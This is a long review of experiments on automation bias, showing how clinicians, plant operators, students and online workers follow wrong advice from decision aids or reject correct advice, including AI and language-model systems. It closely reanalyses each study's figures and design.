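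Later critics questioned whether designers can use the trade-off at all. The automation researcher Kaber objected that individual experiments show inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to him, went further and doubted that anyone can predict performance in a complex workplace from such data, because they thought complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They preferred to derive design principles from observations in realistic settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's concerns. The evidence for the model comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, too few to show whether experts respond differently.

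### Control rooms with AI recommendations

Newer experiments use more realistic plants but provide less evidence about wrong advice. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated plant that makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. Everyone had on-screen procedures for each alarm. About half also had an AI system that predicted the cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and recommended what to do. One part of the system estimated a safe range for a control setting, and another, trained by trial and error, proposed an exact value. If the value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

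Each participant dealt with three faults in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. Those with the AI reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. They did not recover the plant more often, and shutdowns, overheating and other bad outcomes were about equally common in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, although Abbas and colleagues claim an increase in their abstract. When several alarms came at once, participants with the AI found it hard to follow the recommendations precisely and recover the plant. The researchers charted the group averages but did not test which differences could be due to chance.

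The experiment can't measure automation bias, because the researchers treated the AI's recommended value as the best one and counted any departure from it as operator error. Eye tracking showed that some people looked only at the AI's suggestions, some only at the written procedures and some at both. Those who ignored the procedures might have been the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but the researchers never deliberately had the AI give one.

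Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report the same trade-off on this simulator and suggest that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the guidance. Operators may instead have had less need to look around. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the AI opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams, which could mean that they were neglecting the plant or that they had fewer problems to investigate. A planted error would help to decide between these explanations. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also describe an earlier nuclear experiment by Hsieh and others, in which graduate students used an aid for identifying the right procedure in abnormal situations. The experiment did not measure situation awareness. According to Abbas and colleagues, it had 32 participants, and the aid reduced both errors and decision time by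 25%.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) compares four combinations of support tools on the formaldehyde simulator and identifies some behaviours, recorded as people work, that predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm. A control room could in principle use such records to notice when an operator needs help. But the records may not always show this, because in the first AutoCAMS experiment, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they should have.

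### Students and licensed operators

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, acknowledged in a 2022 research report that much of the basis for its human-factors guidance comes from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings. Its researchers have tested control-room tasks on novices and then on formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room.

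Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. Their students were competent at the task, since those who worked by hand diagnosed about nine faults in ten. But they had only hours of practice, on nine possible faults, and nobody's safety was at stake. Licensed operators have years of experience, work in crews and follow written procedures.

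These differences could increase or reduce automation bias. Experienced operators are more likely to notice that a reading doesn't fit, and Manzey and colleagues cite research in which experts gave more attention to the relevant cues when a failure was present. But experienced operators may also have seen the aid give correct advice for years, which no student has. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency also occurs in experts and that simple practice doesn't cure it. To compare the groups fairly, researchers would have to give students and licensed operators the same wrong diagnosis and record what each checked. They would also need a fault for which they could say in advance which readings confirm or rule out the diagnosis. That is much harder in a real plant than in AutoCAMS, because faults in a real plant can combine in ways that no one has listed.

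## Experiments with clinicians reading images and prescribing

In AutoCAMS, a few readings could disprove a diagnosis. Doctors often have less clear evidence, but medical researchers can often recruit practising clinicians and show them real cases with known outcomes.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled experiments of this kind in their systematic review and estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Stuck on Suggestions* repeats the figure but credits it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. The increase is relative, so the number of extra errors depends on how often people are wrong without advice. A doctor who would be wrong on 10 cases in 100 without advice would be wrong on about 13 with wrong advice, and one who would be wrong on 40 would be wrong on about 50. The effect can also vary widely even within one experiment, so the pooled figure is a poor guide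 to any particular task.

### Prescribing with right, wrong and no alerts

Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

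In three scenarios the system gave no alerts. In three others it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

| | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
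|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The system's wrong alerts caused many of these errors by the students. Without alerts, the students' rate of the first kind of error would have been 29 percentage points lower, and their rate of the second kind 57 points lower. In relative terms, wrong alerts increased the first kind of error by 58% and made the second almost nine times as common.

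On these figures, students would still prescribe fewer dangerous medicines with alerts than without them, unless the system overlooked more than about 59% of the dangers. This break-even point was only about 20% for the students in the flight-monitoring and AutoCAMS experiments. It is higher here mainly because the medical students missed half of the dangers when they worked alone. The calculation leaves out the harm from false warnings, which led many students to withhold a medicine that the patient needed.

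Two features of the design may have enlarged the effects. A student could accept a warning by removing the medicine, but had to give a reason to override it. Every scenario contained exactly one real error, and whenever the system overlooked it, it also gave a false warning. A student who noticed that each patient had one problem may have stopped looking once the false warning seemed to have identified it. Some of the missed errors may therefore result from the false warning rather than from the lack of a correct one.

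Neither longer lists of medicines nor interruptions noticeably increased errors when the alerts were wrong. The students made these errors while doing a single task, which counts against the view that automation bias appears only when several tasks compete for attention.

The interruptions also show roughly how many students checked, because they occurred only when a student opened the drug reference. Of the 120 students, 84 were interrupted in the scenario without alerts and 116 in the one with wrong alerts. Nearly all the students who saw wrong alerts therefore seem to have looked up at least one medicine, yet 60% of those 116 still withheld the safe one. Some may have looked up a different medicine. Others may have read the right entry without taking it in, a possibility that Lyell and colleagues raise and that the AutoCAMS experiments support.

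The students were 24 years old on average, and only seven of them had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors would probably recognise more of the dangerous prescriptions unaided, so correct alerts would prevent fewer errors, and wrong alerts might cause errors in more cases that the doctors would otherwise have got right.

### How an average of zero hid two effects

In 2004, Paul Taylor and colleagues published a UK mammography trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers. On average, the software, R2 ImageChecker, made no significant difference to the readers' decisions. The simplest explanation was that they ignored the marks it placed on the images.

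The software's designers meant its marks only to draw attention to things a reader might overlook. Alberdi and colleagues found signs in the trial's data that readers did not use them only in this way. When readers working without the software were unsure about a healthy woman, their decisions with it tended to be closer to "no recall". There was no such shift for women with cancer. Readers may have taken the absence of marks as reassurance.

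In the group's own 2004 experiment, which used films on which the software often failed, readers with the software recalled 52% of all the cancers, compared with 68% for readers without it. The gap appeared both on films with no marks and on films where the software had marked only the wrong places. On the wrongly marked films, readers with the software recalled 53% of the cancers, compared with 66% for readers without it.

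Some readers did not realise how badly the software was performing. Ten of the 20 who used it returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Readers can see a false mark, but nothing on the image shows them where a mark is missing.

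For two of the cancers, none of the 20 readers with the software recalled the woman, but six of the 19 readers without it recalled one woman, and four recalled the other. Yet when experienced readers re-examined these films knowing where the tumours were, at least half of them expected almost nobody to recall either woman. The readers who did recall them may have been reacting to something else on the film. If so, they were right to recall the women, but counting those recalls as detected cancers would be misleading because the readers had not seen the tumours.

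Readers commonly recalled a patient with cancer because of a feature that was not the cancer. The readers in the UK trial had marked each suspicious feature on a paper form, and Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, entered 2,889 of these reports into a database. They excluded the cancers that every reader had recalled, which left 45. About 13.5% of the recalls for these 45 cancers were based on the wrong feature. There were 196 such recalls with the software and 196 without it, but only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer both times.

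The database also let the researchers compare what happened to features the software had marked and features it had not. The 45 cases contained 82 cancerous features.

| Cancerous features | Number | Change in the share that readers judged suspicious when they had the software |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 48 | +2.0 points |
| Unmarked or wrongly marked | 34 | −3.7 points |
| All | 82 | −0.4 points |

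The average is (48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7)/82, or about −0.4 points, which is well within the range of chance. Correct marks helped readers and missing marks hurt them, and both effects were statistically significant, but the trial happened to contain the two in proportions that almost cancelled out.

The loss of 3.7 points is far smaller than the gaps of 13 to 25 points between the two groups in the 2004 experiment. The measures differ, since one counts features and the other counts women, and the 2004 films were unusually difficult. But the trial is the safer guide to how much this software changed what readers did, because it compared readers with themselves, while the experiment compared different people who were not randomly assigned.

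The marks also changed how readers judged harmless features. On these films of women with cancer, a false mark raised the chance that a reader judged the area suspicious by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a true mark. Part of this increase is unavoidable when people are led to look at more places, because each additional place is another chance to misjudge. But readers also seem to have used the software to decide what features were, although its designers intended it only to help find them.

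### Which readers the software helped

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) used the same trial to ask whether the effect depended on the reader and on the cancer. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software, and a reader's ability as the share of cancers she recalled without the software minus the share of healthy women she recalled. Recalling women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

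They then fitted two equations to the decisions, one for readings with the software and one for readings without it. Each equation gives the probability that a reader of a certain ability recalls a cancer of a certain difficulty. The difference between the two probabilities is the estimated effect of the software for that combination.

The estimates suggested a dividing line at an ability of 0.65, with six readers above it and 44 below. For the 44, the software produced a 1.6 percentage point increase in the share of the 45 easier cancers they recalled (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, it produced a 14.5 point decrease in the share of the 15 harder cancers they recalled (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

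The loss is much larger than the gain in percentage points but applies to far fewer readings. The 44 readers each judged 45 easier cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 32 extra recalls in 1,980 readings. The six readers each judged 15 harder cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points amounts to about 13 fewer recalls in 90 readings. The net gain of 19 recalls is only 0.6% of the trial's 3,000 readings of cancers, so it is easily mistaken for no effect.

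There is good reason to doubt the size of the loss. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line after seeing where the effect was, so their confidence intervals are too narrow. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. The top scorers in any test owe some of their lead to luck and tend to do worse in the next. Without the software, the best six readers recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers and the others recalled 29.3%. If that lead were entirely luck, the six would have lost about 11 of the 14.5 points on a second reading even without any effect from the software.

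Povyakalo and colleagues rejected this explanation because a reader's ability score was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers she recalled. That defence is weak because the correlation only narrowly missed significance and the share of cancers recalled is half of the ability score.

To avoid this problem, Alberdi and colleagues' 2008 analysis was based on each reader's ability across all her readings, with and without the software. They still estimated that the best 10% to 20% of readers were more likely to miss moderately difficult features when the software had correctly marked them. The less able majority became less likely to miss such features, by up to about 10 points.

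If the estimate for the best readers is right, the extra misses are interaction errors, since reader and software would each have been right alone. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that good readers may have learned from the many false marks to be instinctively less suspicious of a slightly suspicious feature when it was marked, and also that the marks may simply have distracted them. Neither explanation has been tested by, for example, comparing readers' responses to the same true mark on films with few and with many false marks.

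Newer software does not seem to have removed the problem of missing marks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten National Health Service screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Unlike in the 2004 study, the same readers worked in both conditions, so differences between groups cannot explain the drop. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that at least part of the harm came from how they searched the film, not just how strictly they judged it. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many AI errors.

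### Suggestions from an aid that seemed reliable

The mammography software marked places on a film for the reader to judge. In the 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, the supposed AI system instead suggested a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

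| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right and a large difference when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. If they had simply trusted the system less, they should also have rejected more of its correct suggestions, unless their own knowledge made up for it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar pattern in a diagnostic task, in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, a researcher, explains in the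 article that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

Even the inexperienced radiologists did not always follow the system. They gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms for which it had suggested the right one. A wrong rating after a wrong suggestion also does not prove that the radiologist accepted the suggestion, because the scale has several categories and she may have chosen a different wrong one.

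The researchers simulated the system, making its first ten suggestions correct and 30% of the later ones wrong. A system with that error rate would get ten suggestions in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to think it was much more accurate than it was and to rely on it, at least until the first few errors. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be led to give wrong ratings. Its percentages do not estimate how often this happens in a clinic, because the early suggestions were misleading and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

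It's also unclear how much the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what researchers call automation bias in diagnosis may be a general tendency to follow a credible adviser. If so, telling doctors to be wary of computers in particular would address only part of the problem.

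### When outcomes contradict the aid

The radiologists never found out which suggestions were wrong. In practice, doctors sometimes see how their patients fare, which might correct misplaced trust.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with practising physicians. An AI system classified each fictitious patient as either highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a treatment. All the patients were actually equally sensitive, and the physicians could learn this from the feedback they received as they treated a series of them. The treatment was moderately effective for everyone in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second.

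Vinas and colleagues found that the physicians in both experiments generally trusted the classification and had difficulty learning from the evidence against it. In the second experiment, they also failed to realise that the treatment was useless.

The AutoCAMS students, by contrast, became more careful after a single wrong diagnosis, probably because the feedback was easier for them to interpret. When they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so they could tell from one event that the aid had failed. A physician can't tell from a single patient that a classification is meaningless. She has to compare how many patients recovered in each group, and small numbers can mislead her. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients and she gives it to ten patients with each label. About a quarter of the time, chance alone will produce at least two more cures in the supposedly sensitive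 group, which would seem to confirm the label.

A useless treatment can be equally hard to recognise if some patients recover on their own. A physician who treats nearly everyone has few untreated patients for comparison and may credit the treatment with every recovery. Real outcomes are often harder to learn from than those in the experiment, because they arrive late and patients differ in many other ways. Even doctors with extensive experience of disease may therefore have learned little about how often their software is wrong.

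### Pathologists who met the aid halfway

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

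The AI improved the estimates on average. The typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers also counted how often the experts' estimates fell on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side without the AI moved to the wrong side in line with it. This is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found for negative consultations in other medical tasks. Only 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the right side in line with the AI, so these changes did more harm than good, even though the advice made the estimates more accurate on average.

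The two results are compatible because most experts moved only part of the way towards the AI's number. A statistical model of their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Leaving aside the model's constant, an expert who first said 20% and then saw 40% would end up at about 29%. If the true figure is 22%, this is a negative consultation, even though she moved less than half of the way to the AI's estimate.

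Averaging two estimates is usually sensible because independent errors partly cancel out. This habit probably produced both the overall improvement and some of the 38 negative consultations, so a remedy that stopped experts from moving towards the AI could remove both. Averaging differs from the process Mosier and Skitka described, in which people use the aid's output instead of looking for themselves.

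Some of the 38 changes might have occurred without the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. The experts always worked alone first, and no group repeated the task without advice, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency or from practice.

There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. But under time pressure the errors in these cases were larger, averaging 28 points compared with 19, and the experts gave the AI's estimates slightly more weight. More experienced experts gave them less weight. These comparisons rest on few cases, and a ten-second countdown only roughly imitates a busy day in a pathology department.

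### Endoscopists who ignored correct advice

In other experiments, clinicians make more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that can develop into cancer. They judged the videos with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas with a coloured overlay.

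The published counts cover 1,034 decisions and show whether the AI was right and whether the endoscopist was right with and without its advice. They can be used to sort the errors into the four kinds that arise when a person works with an aid.

| AI | Endoscopist alone | Decisions | Wrong with the AI | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 | Interaction error |
| Right | Wrong | 240 | 154 | Missed rescue |
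| Wrong | Right | 70 | 20 | Inherited error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 79 | Shared failure |

The endoscopists were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the AI, but the AI itself was right 85% of the time. They failed to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right almost eight times as often as they adopted a mistake from the AI. In total, they gave a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice in 16% of all decisions.

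The clinicians still had some automation bias. When the AI was wrong and they had been right alone, they changed to the wrong diagnosis in 20 of 70 cases (29%), or 2% of all decisions. When the AI was right and they had been wrong alone, they corrected themselves in 86 of 240 cases (36%). They were therefore only slightly more willing to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong.

The 11 interaction errors may only reflect inconsistency in the endoscopists' answers. In five of the 84 cases (6%) where both the endoscopist and the AI had been wrong, the endoscopist changed to the right diagnosis against the AI's advice. The advice is unlikely to have caused those changes, so people evidently change some answers for other reasons when they see a video again. Interaction errors were less frequent, occurring in under 2% of the cases where one was possible.

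The paper's abstract overstates the harm by giving 9% as the share of initially correct diagnoses that became incorrect. Of the 710 diagnoses that were correct without the AI, 31 (about 4%) became wrong with it. The 9% is the share of all 122 changed decisions in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct diagnosis despite correct advice.

Roser and colleagues attribute many of the missed rescues to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept advice from software. In interviews, many endoscopists could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". The four experts in the study accounted for five of the 11 cases in which someone abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. These cases are too few to show that expertise makes people resist good advice, but they fit the evidence that experienced clinicians defer less.

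The steadiness of the AI's overlay may also have mattered. The overlay sometimes stayed in place for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered on and off over the same spot. It was steady in 82% of the successful corrections but in only 37.5% of the changes to a wrong diagnosis. Flickering may have been a useful, if accidental, signal that the AI was uncertain.

These endoscopists seem to have behaved very differently from Dratsch's radiologists, but their tasks also differed. The radiologists saw the suggested rating while forming their own. Many of the endoscopists had already given a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output for the same video, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the endoscopists had no such introduction and reported little previous experience with AI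 in endoscopy. The contrast therefore does not show that radiologists are more trusting than endoscopists.

The AI made the endoscopists more confident, and taking it away reduced their confidence but not their accuracy. Much of the extra confidence was justified when the AI agreed with them. The endoscopists and the AI agreed on whether a video showed cancerous change in about 724 of the 1,034 decisions, and both were right in 88% of those. In the other 84, both were wrong, and the endoscopists corrected only five of those mistakes.

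## Trials of advice from language models and large online experiments

The software in the endoscopy experiment highlighted a patch of tissue and left the doctor to decide what it was. A language model gives a diagnosis in full sentences, with reasons, so a reader who accepts the conclusion can also use its reasons to justify it. Researchers have only recently begun to test how people respond when such advice is wrong.

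### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

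Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

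| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The reported difference of 14.0 points is larger than the raw gap because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be slightly stronger by chance. The adjustment implies that, without the planted errors, the group that received them would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the other. The preprint's 95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7 points, includes the raw gap.

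Both gaps understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the whole raw gap came from the flawed cases, where the score would have fallen by about 23 points, to 62%. Some physicians never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the same share consulted it on the flawed cases, the score among those who did fell by about 33 points.

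This training did not prevent the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced them, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a study that did measure unaided accuracy. Among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic task, incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The paper also reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. That is possible only if unaided accuracy was 10% or less, so the figure probably refers to odds.

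### The mistake or the machine

In a 2026 reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that Qazi and colleagues may have measured the effect of inaccurate information from any source. This remains possible because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. The same doubt applies to Dratsch's mammography experiment.

A larger trial could settle the question by adding two groups of physicians who are told that the text came from a colleague or a textbook. One group would get the same text, errors included, and the other would get the correct text. Suppose the errors lower scores by 12 points when physicians think ChatGPT wrote them. If the drop is also 12 points when physicians think a colleague wrote them, believing that the advice came from a machine adds no harm. If the drop is only 4, the other 8 points come from how physicians respond to machines.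 Because this trial would compare two differences in scores, it would need about four times as many physicians as the original, or 176, to be equally precise.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, and asked them to rate the advice and make a diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it had. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not obviously protect them from being misled by it. Physicians with less expertise in the task did not rate the AI-labelled advice lower.

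This result supports the reply but does not settle the case of language models. Humans wrote all the advice, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. A language model might mislead people because its writing is fluent and sounds confident, even if they would respond the same way to a person who wrote like that. To test this, researchers would have to compare the model's prose with, say, a colleague's three-line note under the same label. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the worry about fluent language plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A follow-up experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, again compared AI and human labels, but all of its advice was correct.

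If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the physicians' errors still matter to patients, but a hospital would gain little from having a person sign the same incorrect text.

### Cadets, civilians and unknown aircraft

In the other experiment with both labels, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Everyone in both groups was about the same age and had attended university.

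After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

Whether the adviser was labelled an AI or a human analyst made little difference. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of rounds with the AI and 6.1% with the human analyst, and the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison between advisers is more reliable than the rates themselves. Cadets paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of rounds when testing was extensive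 and 4.6% when it was unfinished, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

These rates combine right and wrong advice. The paper reports how often people followed wrong advice only when it came from the AI, so the published figures don't provide the control-group comparison that Qazi's trial lacked, although the experiment collected the data for one.

In the main result for the AI, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates in only the rounds with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

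Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the cadets' military education and exposure to AI, but skill at the task could also explain it. In practice rounds, without time pressure, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. People who are guessing lose little by accepting the AI's answer. The difference between the groups persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the cadets took part three years later, after ChatGPT had become widely known.

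Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. This is hard to believe, because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have rejected correct advice roughly nine times out of ten. The study probably counted people whose first answer was already correct as rejecting the advice, although they had no reason to change their answer.

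### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on automation bias require people to give an answer. In ordinary life, people can also say they don't know, and wrong advice might do harm by making them less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five online experiments with 3,132 people.

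Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or say they didn't know. Some could consult a language model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
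|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| The same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| The same, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

These figures are for participants whose pay did not depend on their answers. Across those conditions, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Besides replacing blanks with wrong answers, the AI led people to lose about two thirds of the correct answers they would have given. These losses were inherited errors in the strict sense. In the experiment that measured confidence, average ratings rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

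Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. These incentives made people consult the AI less often when they had the choice, and raised accuracy by about 5 to 7 percentage points when AI was available. People with AI still rarely declined to answer. In the fourth experiment, which showed a reminder of the stakes with every question, they declined 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people without AI. Based on the average results, someone with AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents.

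AI did not weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would. The two influences worked largely separately, which suggests that participants could still use their own judgment when they had a reason to.

It is less clear whether they were unreasonable to trust the AI. An answer gains more than it loses on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and people who expect a chatbot to know about films will expect better odds than that. They had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. They overestimated how good it was at this kind of question, which is different from following an aid while a reliable gauge contradicts it, as the students in Skitka's flight-monitoring task did.

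In an interview with IBM Think, Capraro contrasted the results with human advice, saying that people usually combine another person's opinion with their own and move only partway towards it. The experiments had no human adviser, so his comparison relies on other studies, in which people mostly estimated quantities. Participants could not move partway towards an answer such as a hairstyle, and anyone who had no idea of the answer had no opinion to combine with the advice. Attributing the same wrong answers to "a film critic" would have made a fairer comparison.

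In an earlier set of experiments, Shaw and Nave used the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI's answer override one's own thinking. In one experiment, 359 participants followed correct AI advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not nearly well enough to protect themselves from the AI's errors.

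### Effort and attitude among people who check AI output

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied people paid to check an AI's output. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

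Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This extra task made them accept more wrong figures, as the effort-saving explanation predicts, but it also made them reject fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra task and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. In signal detection terms, the workers seem to have raised their threshold for objecting without becoming worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. The extra task is still a bad idea for a firm that mainly fears missed errors.

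A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their views on AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them careful. Still, this study comes closer to connecting each person's trust to their own decisions, which Choudhury's study of nurses and physicians could not do.

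Early accuracy and a financial incentive made no difference, though both should matter according to other theories. Workers who saw three correct figures at the start were no more trusting afterwards than those who saw three wrong ones, although Dratsch's experiment relied on such an opening to establish the software's credibility. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win.

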